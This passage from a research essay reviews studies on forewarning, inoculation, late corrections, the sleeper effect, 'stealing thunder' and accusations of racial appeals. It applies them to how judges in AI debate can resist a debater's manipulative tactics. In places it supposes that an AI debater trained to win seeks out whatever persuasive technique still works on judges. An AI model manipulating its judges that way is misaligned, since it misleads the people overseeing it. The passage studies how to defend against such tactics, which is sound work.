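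An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), does not settle the matter. It combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants, but only 12 of the studies reported how well people told credible from false information. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, it found that inoculation improved discernment overall. But in the studies it shares with the critical reanalysis, inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news.

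The results may conflict partly because the studies define a bad message differently. In the video experiments, a bad post was one that used the technique people had just learned about, so recognizing the technique better counted as better discrimination. In tests with true and false headlines, recognizing the technique helps only if false headlines use it more often than true ones. Training could therefore reliably help people spot the technique but do little to help them tell true claims from false ones, which is what a debate judge needs to do.

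Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why Bad News might not help people identify the truth. The game concentrates on fake news and spends little time on recognizing true news. Some of the techniques it covers also appear in good journalism. Reputable American newspapers, for example, covered COVID-19 in a highly polarized way. And people can often tell true headlines from false ones by intuition, so explicit rules may add little.

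Feedback might address some of these problems. Leder and colleagues (2024) added exercises in which players learned whether their judgments were correct, and reported better discernment, mainly because people became better at recognizing real news. But the improvements in discrimination with feedback were small, between 0.06 and 0.19 in the reanalyses that Seabrooke and colleagues list. One of these experiments made people slightly more willing to accept headlines, rather than less.

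There is also evidence that inoculation can reduce belief in false claims without reducing belief in true ones. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, participants who received an inoculation that stressed accuracy became slightly better at identifying false statements in favor of delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). Their judgments of true statements in favor of delay did not change meaningfully, and neither did their judgments of statements that supported action.

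General suspicion is a smaller problem for a debate judge than for someone reading the news, because doubting both debaters equally rarely changes the verdict. But a lesson about jargon might make judges suspicious mainly of the debater with the more technical case.

### How long the lessons last and how far they reach

Researchers have usually tested people right after the lesson, as in 35 of the 42 studies in Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis. Banas and Rains found that resistance was about the same soon after an inoculation and after a moderate delay, but declined after two weeks.

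Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) followed players of Bad News for longer. Players who were tested regularly kept rating fake news as less reliable for at least three months. Without regular testing, the effect had largely disappeared after two months. The tests seem to have acted as reminders.

The lasting effects are less clear, but people who played Bad News seem to have remained more suspicious without becoming more accurate. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of the experiment with regular testing, the players' discrimination was 88% before the game and averaged 88% in the later tests. Their response bias rose from −0.16 to 0.14, while that of people who had not played rose from −0.21 to −0.14.

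van der Linden and colleagues report that the effect of their Instagram video lasted five months, which is surprisingly long for 19 seconds of teaching. Their measure was whether people identified manipulation in a headline. People may remember what emotional manipulation looks like for longer than they remain generally on guard, but the two kinds of study differ in too many ways to be sure.

Training helps people less with techniques they were not taught. In Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden's *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022), the effect was 0.37 for techniques that people had learned about and 0.10 for techniques they had not. With an effect of 0.10, the average trained person does better than 54% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

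Even this limited transfer may not involve any skill, because people who had become generally more suspicious would also resist techniques nobody had taught them. The reanalyses in Seabrooke and colleagues' list lend this some support. In the first experiment of the same paper, discrimination hardly changed (d = 0.02) while response bias rose by 0.37. In the second, discrimination rose by 0.13 with one set of headlines and 0.05 with the other.

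Forgetting matters little for a judge in an AI debate, since the organizers can repeat a lesson before each session. Narrow transfer is a bigger problem. A debater trained to win will tend to find whatever technique still works, and learning to spot false experts and loaded language would give judges little help against a technique that nobody has described to them.

### What a refutation adds to a warning

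A general warning about misinformation doesn't identify which claims are false, and it tends to lower belief in true ones too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered people's belief in both true and false headlines.

An article on the teaching website 1619 Education describes van der Linden's online experiment with more than 2,000 people, which compared a general warning with a more specific one. Participants initially thought, on average, that 70% of scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. Their estimates rose when they read that the real figure was 97%, but the increase disappeared when they also read that over 31,000 American scientists had signed a petition disputing the consensus. When participants were warned beforehand about exactly this kind of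 claim, their final estimate was about 84%.

The specific warning explained what was wrong with the petition, including that very few of its signers were climate scientists and that some of the names were fake. The general warning said only that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree. The general warning left an increase of about 6.5 points, while the specific one left an increase of about 14, so the refutation roughly doubled the protection. The refutation also gave people something they could check, whereas people given the general warning had to take a claim about somebody's motives on trust.

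Examples probably help too, but the evidence is less direct. The videos and games all combine an example with an explanation of the technique, so we cannot tell from them how much either adds. The closest test is Sagarin and colleagues' third study, in which students did best when the example was one that had just fooled them. This suggests that an example is most useful when it convinces people that the lesson applies to them.

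This evidence suggests that the most useful part of Bob's alert about "nominal modal stiffness" is his explanation that the phrase means only that the bridge does not wobble much. If he had just called the phrase jargon, the judge would have had a reason to distrust Alice but no way to tell how much of her point remained without it.

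## Alerts that come after the message

In the footbridge debate, Bob can guess that Alice will cite the May inspection, but he can't complain about the phrase "nominal modal stiffness" until she has used it. A rival can name most tactics only after the judge has heard them. Wood and Quinn included only warnings that came before the message, so their average of −0.38 doesn't measure how well a late alert works.

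A late alert has a disadvantage. Forewarned listeners can think of counterarguments during the speech, but those warned afterwards have already formed a view and must go back over the arguments from memory.

If Alice speaks well, the listener may also have formed a good opinion of her, which Bob then has to overcome. Greenberg and Miller, in *The Effects of Low Credible Sources on Message Acceptance*, gave 45 members of a parent-teacher group an article in favor of building schools underground. Those who learned nothing about its source rated the source's trustworthiness 5.1 out of 7, apparently because they assumed that such a good article must have come from a good source. The others first read that the article came from salesmen recently indicted for unethical business practices, and a third of them still called the source "quite trustworthy".

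On the other hand, a late alert can point to an exact sentence, and the judge knows which sentence Bob means.

### Early experiments on when to warn

In 1964 Charles and Sara Kiesler compared warnings of persuasive intent given before and after a message. The early warning reduced persuasion and the late one had no effect. The Kieslers had predicted this from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people try to get rid of conflicts among their beliefs. Someone who expects manipulation can do this most easily by rejecting the message, but someone who has already read the message can more easily reject the warning. In a 1992 experiment by Fukada and Arikura, a late warning made people agree with the message more.

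Fukada (1999), in *Effect of afterwarning on persuasion and its mediating mechanism*, suspected that the earlier results were due to the procedure, because people in both earlier experiments had to state their opinion immediately after the warning, with no time to think of objections. Fukada therefore ran two experiments in which Japanese students read an article calling for stricter university grading. Some of them then read that its author was trying to persuade them.

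In the first experiment, among students who waited five minutes before answering, those who got the warning reported more and stronger objections to the article than those who didn't. But the article had not persuaded anybody, so there was no attitude change for the warning to undo.

In the second experiment, 170 students read either an improved version of the grading article or an unrelated article. Those who read the grading article then spent about ten minutes either writing down their thoughts about it or solving puzzles that kept them from thinking about it. The table shows how strongly they agreed, on a 7-point scale, that Japanese universities grade leniently and set too few exams. Students who had read the unrelated article averaged 3.06.

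| Activity after the article | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down thoughts | 4.25 | 4.43 |
| Solving puzzles | 4.00 | 4.85 |

The warning worked only on the students doing puzzles, although Fukada had expected it to work best on those who had time to think. For the puzzle group, it removed 0.85 points of the article's 1.79-point effect, a little under half, which is similar to the result of a forewarning in Fukada's 1986 experiment. These students also thought less of the article's author, so they may simply have trusted the source less. Among the students who wrote down their thoughts, the warning increased objections, but only to about the number of favorable thoughts (an average of 2.88 objections and 2.74 favorable thoughts), which may be why their opinions hardly changed.

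The result is fairly weak, since the difference between the two activities could be due to chance and the warning had no significant effect on whether students wanted stricter grading. Still, it shows that a late warning can reduce persuasion, and that people can discount a message afterwards without finding fault with its arguments.

### Disclosures before and after a television program

Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (2013), in *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?*, found that a late alert could work better than an early one. They studied product placement, in which a company pays to have its product appear in a program. In one experiment, described in University of Colorado Boulder's *Covert product placements in TV shows increase consumers’ memories and brand attitudes* (2013), people watched a sitcom that showed a breakfast cereal for a few seconds. Compared with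 viewers who saw a made-up brand, those who saw a real one were more than three times as likely to name it among the first three cereals that came to mind, and they liked it much more.

Viewers who learned before the program that it contained paid placements were no more likely than usual to name the cereal, but they still liked it more. Viewers who learned this afterward neither named the cereal more often nor liked it more. Campbell thinks a later disclosure alerts people to how the placement may have affected them. An early disclosure may also be hard to use, because viewers have to spot a brief placement while following the story.

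The meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues supports this, since labels shown after sponsored content affected brand attitudes more than other labels did. But Boerman and van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies of such disclosures and found inconclusive effects on brand attitudes and on how critically people think about the content. A disclosure before or during a program lets viewers examine the placement as they watch, and in some experiments they seem to have done so. Late disclosure is therefore not always more effective.

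A breakfast cereal placement in a sitcom also differs from a debate speech because it includes no reasons to buy the cereal, so a viewer who disregards it loses no evidence.

### Correcting an answer or changing a belief

A viewer who learns about the placement may leave the cereal off her list even though it was the first one she thought of. So Campbell and colleagues refer to correcting "stated recall", meaning what people report remembering. Their first experiment showed that people can do this on purpose, since viewers told to avoid being influenced corrected both the brands they listed and their ratings of them.

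A debate judge can do the same. After Bob's alert she might think, "I found Alice convincing, but some of that was the jargon, so I'll mark her down." Her verdict changes even though Alice's case seems as strong to her as before. Or Bob might explain what the jargon means, and she might see that it gave little support to Alice's conclusion. Her score could be the same either way, but if she only marked Alice down, she has to remember to do so each time the question comes up.

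Deliberate correction also takes effort. *Brand placement disclosure effects on persuasion* reports two experiments in which disclosures increased resistance among viewers who had not first done a task meant to wear down their self-control. Psychologists dispute whether self-control wears down with use, but a judge at the end of a long technical debate may well have little energy left to correct her first impression.

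The best evidence, from *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), shows little sign that an alert makes listeners correct too much. This meta-analysis covers experiments in which people received a persuasive message along with a reason to distrust it, called a discounting cue. The cue was usually a disreputable source and sometimes a note that the message was false. Twenty-six data sets allowed a comparison with people who had received no message. People given the cue still ended up slightly closer to the speaker's position (d = 0.19), and they did not end up more than 0.02 further away from it in any data set.

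This makes it unlikely that people usually react to a cue by turning against the message altogether. It doesn't rule out overcorrection, because the messages contained arguments, some of which may have been good. Suppose a judge gives Alice's claim 50 out of 100 before her speech. Alice's evidence is worth 10 points and her jargon adds another 6, raising the score to 66. After Bob's alert about the jargon, the judge should return to 60. If she drops to 53, she has overcorrected by 7 points. But she is still above where she started, so researchers who compared her only with people who heard no speech would conclude that Alice had persuaded her.

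### How much of a false claim survives correction

Researchers have studied factual corrections that come after a message far more than alerts about technique that come after it. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples totaling 6,878 people to calculate how much false information changed beliefs, how much a correction reduced that influence, and how much of it remained.

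| Comparison | Effect size d |
|---|---|
| False information against none | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Correction against no correction | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| False information with a correction against none | 0.75 to 1.06 |

Corrections therefore had a large effect but left much of the misinformation's influence in place. With a remaining effect of d = 0.75, the average person who has read both the false claim and its correction believes the claim more strongly than about 77% of people who never read the claim do. Corrections seem to have removed a little under half of the influence if we divide the correction effects by the original ones, but about two-thirds if we go by the effects that remained. The estimates differ because not every study made all three comparisons.

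Corrections worked less well, and more of the false belief persisted, when people had thought of their own reasons for the claim. While Alice is speaking, an attentive judge may think of her own reasons why the bridge could stay open, such as how few people cross it in winter. Bob can answer only the arguments he has heard, so the judge may still find her own reasons convincing after he replies.

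According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, corrections that explained in detail why a claim was wrong tended to reduce belief more than those that just labeled it wrong. But more of the false belief also persisted in studies with detailed corrections, possibly because researchers wrote the most detailed corrections for the claims that were hardest to dislodge. The greater reduction in belief from detailed corrections is another reason for Bob to explain Alice's jargon as well as name it.

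Later research suggests that the effects in this table are too large for many real topics. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues traced this result to averaging the influence that corrections removed with the influence that remained, which was given a minus sign. Suppose a false claim raises belief by 20 points and a correction takes away 10. The correction has removed half of the claim's influence, but the average of +10 and −10 is zero. The statistics blog Data Colada made the same objection, comparing the procedure to averaging the pounds a dieter lost with the pounds the dieter failed to lose.

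Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend combining the two, partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both. They also say they never claimed that corrections have no effect. Taken separately, the effect of corrections was 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50), about a third of the 2017 figure. This may still be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that researchers tend not to publish corrections that fail. The evidence suggests that late corrections of scientific claims help modestly.

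In all this research, the corrections were about facts. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refutations seem to work better than advance warnings. According to the paper, no known study of this kind had tested a bare warning given after the misinformation. Researchers have tested late warnings mostly on eyewitnesses given misleading information about an event. We therefore have much better evidence that Bob's point about the June flood would work than that his complaint about jargon would.

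### True and false tags on headlines

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, gave people the same correction at different times. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

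Showing the tags after the headlines reduced errors by 25.3% compared with the control group. Showing them alongside the headlines reduced errors by 8.6%. Showing them beforehand increased errors by 6.6% in the first experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the second. The late tags lowered belief in false headlines and raised belief in true ones, so they improved judgment rather than making people suspicious of everything.

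Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and its correction, and that the correction fades. If false beliefs persisted because people refuse to change their minds, a tag shown before the claim should have worked best, since people would not yet have had a belief to change. The researchers think a late tag is more memorable because it works as feedback on a judgment the person has just made. People tend to remember feedback well when it surprises them, either because they were confidently wrong or because a guess turned out to be right.

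This suggests that it might help for a debate judge to write down a provisional score for Alice before hearing Bob. The 2017 meta-analysis found that people who produce reasons for a claim are harder to correct, which is a reason not to ask the judge to justify that score.

But the comparison with debate has limits. The tags were correct verdicts on single sentences, and they marked true headlines as well as false ones. The judge can't rely on Bob's verdicts, and he has no reason to tell her when Alice is right. We also don't know which timing worked best on the same day, because Brashier and colleagues compared the groups only after a week.

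### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The film's effect on their opinions was greater after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's group called this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect, and first thought the soldiers had forgotten the film's untrustworthy source. In later experiments, people could still name an untrustworthy source weeks afterwards, so Hovland and Walter Weiss proposed that people remember both the source and the message but stop connecting them.

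The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce, and some reviewers gave up on it. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 17 experiments and found that it mostly appeared when people learned about the source after the message. They explained that the message and the information about its source act like two opposing messages whose influence fades at different rates. Whichever comes first has the longer-lasting influence, so information about the source that comes later can cancel the message at first but wear off sooner.

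Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets, with an average of 18 days between the message and the first follow-up. On average, people who had a reason to distrust the message became slightly more persuaded over time (d = 0.08), while those who heard it from a credible source became less persuaded (d = −0.21). But people who had received no message also shifted by 0.08, so these results show only that a distrusted message keeps its influence better than a trusted one.

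Persuasion clearly increased under particular conditions. The table shows how much it changed between the first measurement and the follow-up for people who received a discounting cue.

| Audience | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Read the message repeatedly | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic with little consequence for them | −0.01 | 0.09 |
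| Topic with immediate consequences | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Little or moderate knowledge of the topic | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| High knowledge of the topic | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The effect appeared, with an average size of about 0.25, when the cue came last and people were able and motivated to think about the message. If half of an audience sided with the speaker just after the cue, about 60% would do so at the follow-up. Careful readers are more susceptible because they absorb the arguments, which then last, while the cue is a single remark that takes little thought. In an experiment by Mazursky and Schul, people read a car advertisement and then a disclaimer. Those who had imagined driving the car and written down their thoughts about the arguments became more persuaded over time (0.59). Among those not given these instructions, the change was small enough to be chance (−0.26).

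The increase was larger in studies where fewer people could recall the cue, though only 11 data sets reported this. In one experiment by Gruder and colleagues, no more than 6% of participants in any group recalled it at the follow-up. Explicit notes saying that a message was false also produced a larger sleeper effect (0.22) than disreputable sources did (0.02). This is partly because the notes always came after the message, but their effect still tended to wear off more than that of other cues that came after it. Bob's alerts may wear off in the same way, because they look more like these notes than like a fact about who Alice is.

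A sleeper effect can correct a judge's mistake. If Alice's arguments were sound and the judge rejected them only because Bob complained about her jargon, forgetting the complaint moves the judge closer to the truth.

The headline experiments seem to contradict this research, since their late tags had the more lasting effect. The materials probably explain much of the difference. A headline contains hardly any argument, so after a week there is little to remember except whether it was true. The messages in the sleeper experiments averaged about 500 words and usually contained several arguments, which people could remember after forgetting why they had rejected them. A debate speech is more like these messages than like a headline.

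### Verdicts now and beliefs later

It doesn't matter that an alert's effect will fade if the judge decides at the end of the debate. In the sleeper experiments, a late cue worked well at first on people who were able and motivated to think. Right after the message, they were only 0.11 closer to the speaker's position than people who had received no message, compared with 0.29 for people who got the cue early or had less ability or motivation to think. The difference is borderline, but it gives no reason to expect a late alert to be weaker when the judge votes. She should probably have a few minutes before voting, because warnings failed when people had to answer at once. She should also hear what was wrong with the argument, since Fukada's students, left to think for themselves, found about as much to like in the article as to object to.

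Many verdicts in AI debate are of this kind because they are used immediately as training signals. One example is Kenton and colleagues' two-turn game, in which Bob speaks last.

The situation is different for a town councilor who watches the footbridge debate in October and votes on the repair budget in March. By then she may remember the bridge's good stiffness figures and clean inspection but forget why she discounted them. If Bob can predict a tactic, he should name it before Alice speaks, because cues given before the message did not wear off in the sleeper experiments. For tactics he can't predict, the organizers could print his objection in the transcript, next to the passage it concerns, and give it to her again before the vote. She could also write down her verdict and reasons in October, while she still remembers both sides.

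## When the alert comes from an opponent

Printing Bob's objection next to Alice's speech will not help the councilor much if she thinks he would have objected to anything Alice said. Bob gains if the councilor distrusts Alice, whether or not the speech contains a tactic, so the councilor has to decide how far to trust his alert.

### What an interested party's alert tells a judge

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's speech is manipulative, and Bob then says that it is. How much the judge should change this estimate depends on h, the chance that Bob makes the accusation when it is true, and f, the chance that he makes it when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the accusation is true is now h / (h + f).

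If Bob alleges manipulation in 95% of the debates where it occurred and in 90% of those where it did not, the probability of manipulation when he alleges it is 0.95 / 1.85, or about 51%. He catches nearly every real case, but the judge learns almost nothing because he also alleges manipulation in nearly every clean speech. She would learn more from his silence, which lowers the probability to about 33%, because he stays silent about 5% of manipulative speeches and 10% of clean ones.

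Now suppose the judge can check the passage Bob complains about, and she counts only the accusations that pass her check. If Bob makes an accusation that passes against 80% of manipulative speeches and 10% of clean ones, such an accusation raises the probability that Alice's speech is manipulative from 50% to about 89%. Bob is as eager to accuse Alice as before, but the judge doesn't have to trust him as long as his false accusations usually fail her check.

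She also has to consider how common manipulation is. If one speech in ten is manipulative, an accusation that passes the check raises the probability that the speech is manipulative from 10% to 47%, so the accusation is still slightly more likely to be false than true. An unchecked accusation raises the probability only to about 10.5%.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study a related problem. They ask when a decision maker can depend on people who know more than she does and want her to decide a certain way. In their model, these people can leave things out or speak vaguely, but they cannot lie, for example because she can verify what they tell her. A sophisticated decision maker may then need only one informant, because she assumes the worst about anything he leaves out, which gives him a reason to disclose it.

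A naive decision maker takes what she hears at face value and never wonders what is missing, so a single informant can mislead her by choosing what to reveal. Competition can protect her if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a two-sided contest, if she is about to make a decision that she would not make with full information, one side would do better if she had that information and can tell her the rest. In the footbridge debate, a naive judge who sees only the clean inspection report from May will keep the bridge open. Bob wants it closed, so he tells her about the flood in June.

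The argument works for the flood because the judge can look up the date. It doesn't work for Bob's claim that Alice chose her phrase about stiffness to sound expert, since the judge can't verify Alice's intentions and Bob could make the claim even if it were false. The model also assumes that the decision maker draws the right conclusion once she has all the facts. Jargon and false authority can make her give the facts the wrong weight, and more facts won't necessarily correct that.

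### Lawyers who disclose damaging facts first

Courtroom experiments on what trial lawyers call "stealing thunder" provide the most direct test of an opponent's alert. A lawyer or witness steals thunder by revealing a damaging fact before the other side can. Alice would do this if she mentioned the June flood herself.

In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested the tactic on students acting as jurors. In the civil case, a shipyard worker exposed to asbestos had died of lung cancer. An expert used the worker's medical records to testify that asbestos was the cause, but had said in an earlier trial that this method was not scientifically valid.

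According to *Playing with Fire*, Stanchi's (2008) review of this research for lawyers, 43% of jurors found for the worker's side when the defense brought up the earlier testimony. When the expert brought it up himself, 65% did, even though he gave the same explanation in both versions. Among jurors who never heard about it, 58% found for the worker's side.

*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) tested whether an opponent could defeat the tactic by exposing it. In the fictional trial, a driver was charged with vehicular homicide after a head-on collision, and the damaging fact was that he had been drinking at a party beforehand. Mock jurors were less likely to find him guilty if he admitted this under questioning by his own lawyer than if the prosecutor drew it out of him.

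In another version, the driver made the same admission, and the prosecutor accused him during cross-examination of trying to manipulate the jury by revealing it first. According to Stanchi, findings of guilt then did not differ significantly from those in the version where the prosecutor had revealed the drinking. When the prosecutor only repeated the fact, or ignored it, the tactic still worked. The accusation, rather than the reminder about the drinking, therefore seems to have stopped the tactic from working.

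This is probably the best evidence that an opponent can neutralize a tactic by naming it. Jurors who heard about the drinking from the driver had considered it weaker and less damaging evidence. Dolnik and colleagues think these jurors changed its meaning to make sense of a defendant who volunteers something against his own interest. The prosecutor's accusation gave jurors another explanation for his admission. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the accusation cancelled the tactic's effect exactly.

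The jurors could check only part of the prosecutor's accusation. They had heard the driver mention the drinking first, but could not know why he did. The experiment also did not test a clearly false accusation, so it cannot show whether jurors would have rejected one.

It also does not show that the accusation made the verdicts more accurate. The trial was fictional, and jurors who hear a damaging fact from the prosecutor may give it too much weight. Weimann-Saks (2013), in a Hebrew article on immunity to stealing thunder, notes that these jurors may suspect the defendant of hiding the fact. If so, an accusation that makes jurors that suspicious again replaces one error in weighing the fact with another.

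Stealing thunder is also an odd tactic to discourage, because it tells the judge something she needs to know. If Alice mentions the flood and explains why the foundations are still sound, the judge learns about it earlier and from the side it hurts. Bob can truthfully reply that Alice mentioned it only because he was about to. If judges then treat Alice as badly as if she had hidden the flood, she may as well say nothing and hope that Bob has not heard of it. Stanchi points out that lawyers are already tempted to do this, since in most of the experiments the defendant did best when nobody mentioned the damaging fact.

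Some jurors may notice a tactic without an opponent pointing it out. Stanchi describes an experiment by Howard and colleagues (2006) that varied how carefully mock jurors could follow a trial. Some heard a quiet, fast recording with complex language while also rating its sound quality. In this group, stealing thunder, where the defense reveals a damaging fact itself, reduced guilty verdicts. Jurors who could give the case their full attention were, if anything, more likely to convict when the defense had done this. Howard and colleagues suggest that these jurors either overcorrected for a tactic they had noticed or resented it. An accusation from the prosecutor might have biased them further toward conviction.

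Weimann-Saks tested the tactic on retired judges, who have long experience of lawyers, and on other retirees, using a case adapted from Dolnik and colleagues. Among the 102 retirees who had never been judges, those who read the version with stolen thunder felt more favorably toward the defendant, averaging 7.00 on a 10-point scale, compared with 4.72 for those who read that the prosecutor had revealed the fact. Among the 25 retired judges, the tactic had no significant effect. However, 25 judges are too few to show that judges were immune, and the tactic did not significantly change the other retirees' ratings of guilt and punishment either. The judges may also have read the case more carefully, so we cannot tell whether knowing the tactic protected them.

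Kotowski's (2004) master's thesis, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, tested whether people discount a disclosure when they can see the motive for themselves. In its three scenarios, 180 students read about someone who revealed something damaging, and some of them learned that another person could have revealed it anyway. Kotowski expected these students to find the speaker less trustworthy and less persuasive, but the results did not fit the predictions. People may be less affected by the facts behind an accusation than by an opponent stating it outright, though nobody has compared the two directly.

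### Candidates who call an attack racist

Political candidates also accuse each other of manipulation, and researchers have studied one such accusation in detail. It concerns implicit racial appeals, which are messages that refer to race subtly, usually through pictures. In the 1988 American presidential campaign, supporters of George Bush attacked his opponent, Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis, over Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on furlough from a state prison.

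The political scientist Tali Mendelberg argued in her 2001 book *The Race Card* that such appeals work only while voters do not notice that they are about race. Nearly all white Americans accept a norm of racial equality. Once somebody points out the racial content, she reasoned, voters will reject the message and stop their racial attitudes from influencing their judgment. Her evidence included surveys from the 1988 campaign, which showed that racial attitudes influenced opinions of the candidates least in the last phase, after Jesse Jackson and others had called the Horton appeal racial.

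The surveys cannot isolate the effect of the accusation. Tokeshi and Mendelberg (2015) acknowledge in *Countering Implicit Appeals* that news coverage, which had shown Horton's picture, also began to mention his race at about the same time. That change could have weakened the appeal by itself.

The political scientists Gregory Huber and John Lapinski dispute the theory behind the claim. They found that implicit racial appeals were no more effective than explicit ones. The sociology website The Society Pages describes their case as particularly strong for less educated voters, who did not react against explicit appeals, although Mendelberg's theory predicts that they would. If an openly racial message does not put a voter off, an opponent gains little by telling that voter that a subtle message is racial.

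Tokeshi and Mendelberg tested the accusation in a 2013 experiment. They showed 766 white Americans a news story about an invented Senate primary. One candidate, a sitting governor, had pardoned a former congressman with eight felony convictions, including one for an assault that put a police officer in the hospital. His rival's advertisement showed the governor and the congressman side by side. The researchers altered the photographs so that each man appeared either Black or white. Participants rated both candidates, read one of six versions of what the governor did next, and rated the candidates again.

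In one version, the governor called the advertisement an attempt to stir up racial fears. In another, he made the same complaint without mentioning race. In a third, he explained that the trial judge had recommended the pardon and that a parole board with members appointed by both parties had approved it 5–0. The table shows when the governor's support rose significantly relative to his rival's.

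| Governor's reply | White governor, Black convict | Black governor, white convict | Black governor, Black convict | White governor, white convict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the advertisement racial | Rose | No clear change | No clear change | Not tested |
| Calls it divisive, without mentioning race | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Explains the pardon | Rose | Rose | No clear change | Rose |
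| Explains the pardon and calls the advertisement racial | Rose | Rose | Rose | Not tested |
| Attacks the rival on the economy | Rose | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Does not reply | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The accusation of racism helped only a white governor linked to a Black convict, the situation closest to the Horton case. Even that result is doubtful, because the accusation did not clearly help any governor in an earlier version of the experiment with 670 white participants. The explanation helped in every version.

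The general complaint that the advertisement was divisive helped nobody. It resembles an alert in which Bob says Alice is trying to frighten the judge but cites nothing specific. The explanation of the pardon was mainly a refutation, although it began by calling the advertisement a distortion of the truth. It gave voters specific facts they could have looked up if the election had been real. Voters could see for themselves which photographs the rival had used, but not whether the rival meant to exploit race.

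Adding the accusation to the explanation made little difference in most cases. For a Black governor linked to a white convict, the two replies were about equally effective. When both men were Black, the combined reply did somewhat better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Its p-value was 0.09, and the study used a threshold of 0.01 because it made over 100 comparisons.

These results concern support for a candidate, so they do not show whether the replies led to better judgments. A voter might reasonably object to the pardon even after recognizing that the photographs appealed to racial fears. The explanation at least addressed the issue behind the attack, whether the governor should have granted the pardon.

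An experiment on the 2016 presidential election suggests that an accusation may mostly affect people who are already receptive to it. *Does Calling Out Racial Appeals Work?* reports that white Americans with conservative views on race did not reduce their support for Donald Trump when a politician called one of his campaign's appeals racist, although racially liberal whites became less favorable to him. According to Mendelberg's theory, the accusation should have worked on the conservatives, because the appeal was meant to activate their racial attitudes. If debate judges respond the same way, Bob's alerts will have the least effect on the judges whom Alice's tactic influences most.

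### Answering an attack before it arrives

A campaign that expects an attack can inoculate voters by refuting it before they hear it. Michael Pfau and Michael Burgoon (1988) tested this during the 1986 South Dakota Senate race between James Abdnor and Tom Daschle. It was a hard test because these voters, unlike the students in McGuire's experiments, had already heard many arguments. Researchers estimated that residents had been exposed to more than 300 advertisements for the two candidates.

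Stanchi reports that voters who received an inoculation message were less supportive of a later attack advertisement and less likely to move toward the candidate behind it than voters who received no message. The message worked about equally well whether it answered the point the advertisement raised or a different one. Its effect was strongest after one week, weaker after two, and weakest after three.

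The refutations gave voters something they could, in principle, check. Protection against attacks the refutations didn't address is harder to interpret, because a voter who resists such an attack may be rejecting a sound criticism. The experiment measured resistance without separating fair attacks from unfair ones. Inoculation also worked best on people who identified strongly with a party, so it may work less well on a debate judge, who is supposed to favor neither side.

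Pfau and other colleagues compared inoculation with a later refutation during the 1988 presidential campaign. Some attacks concerned the candidates' positions, such as Dukakis's record on crime, and others concerned their character. Among strong party supporters, inoculation worked better than a later refutation. Among people with weak party ties, a later refutation worked better than inoculation alone against attacks on a candidate's position, but worse against attacks on character. This suggests that if the judge is undecided, Bob might do better to answer Alice's argument after she makes it, though he could still warn the judge about personal attacks in advance.

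### Using the opponent's own message as a reminder

An opponent who cannot afford to answer every repetition of an advertisement can try to make the advertisement remind people of the answer. In *Poison Parasite Counter*, Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2021) tested a way to do this in seven experiments with 3,679 participants. They put accusations of dishonesty on a close copy of the original advertisement and expected people who later saw the original to remember the accusations.

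In the first, 297 Americans saw a campaign advertisement for a fictional candidate, Walter McKinley. They then saw one of two response advertisements, mixed in with other material. Both made the same accusations, but one put them on a copy of McKinley's advertisement and the other used a different design. After seeing the original again, people who had seen the copy rated themselves 0.61 standard deviations less likely to vote for McKinley than people who had seen the other design, and rated him 0.70 standard deviations less honest.

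In a second experiment, the two designs worked equally well when participants rated McKinley immediately after the response advertisement. The copy worked better only later, after participants had seen other material and then McKinley's original advertisement again. The method therefore helps people remember an accusation rather than making it more convincing when they first hear it.

The advantage lasted in an experiment with 330 people who completed five surveys over about two weeks. By the end, they had seen McKinley's advertisement nine times and a response only once. On the last day, people who had seen the ordinary response were no longer significantly less willing to vote for McKinley than people who had seen no response. People who had seen the copy were still 0.74 standard deviations less willing than those who had seen the ordinary response.

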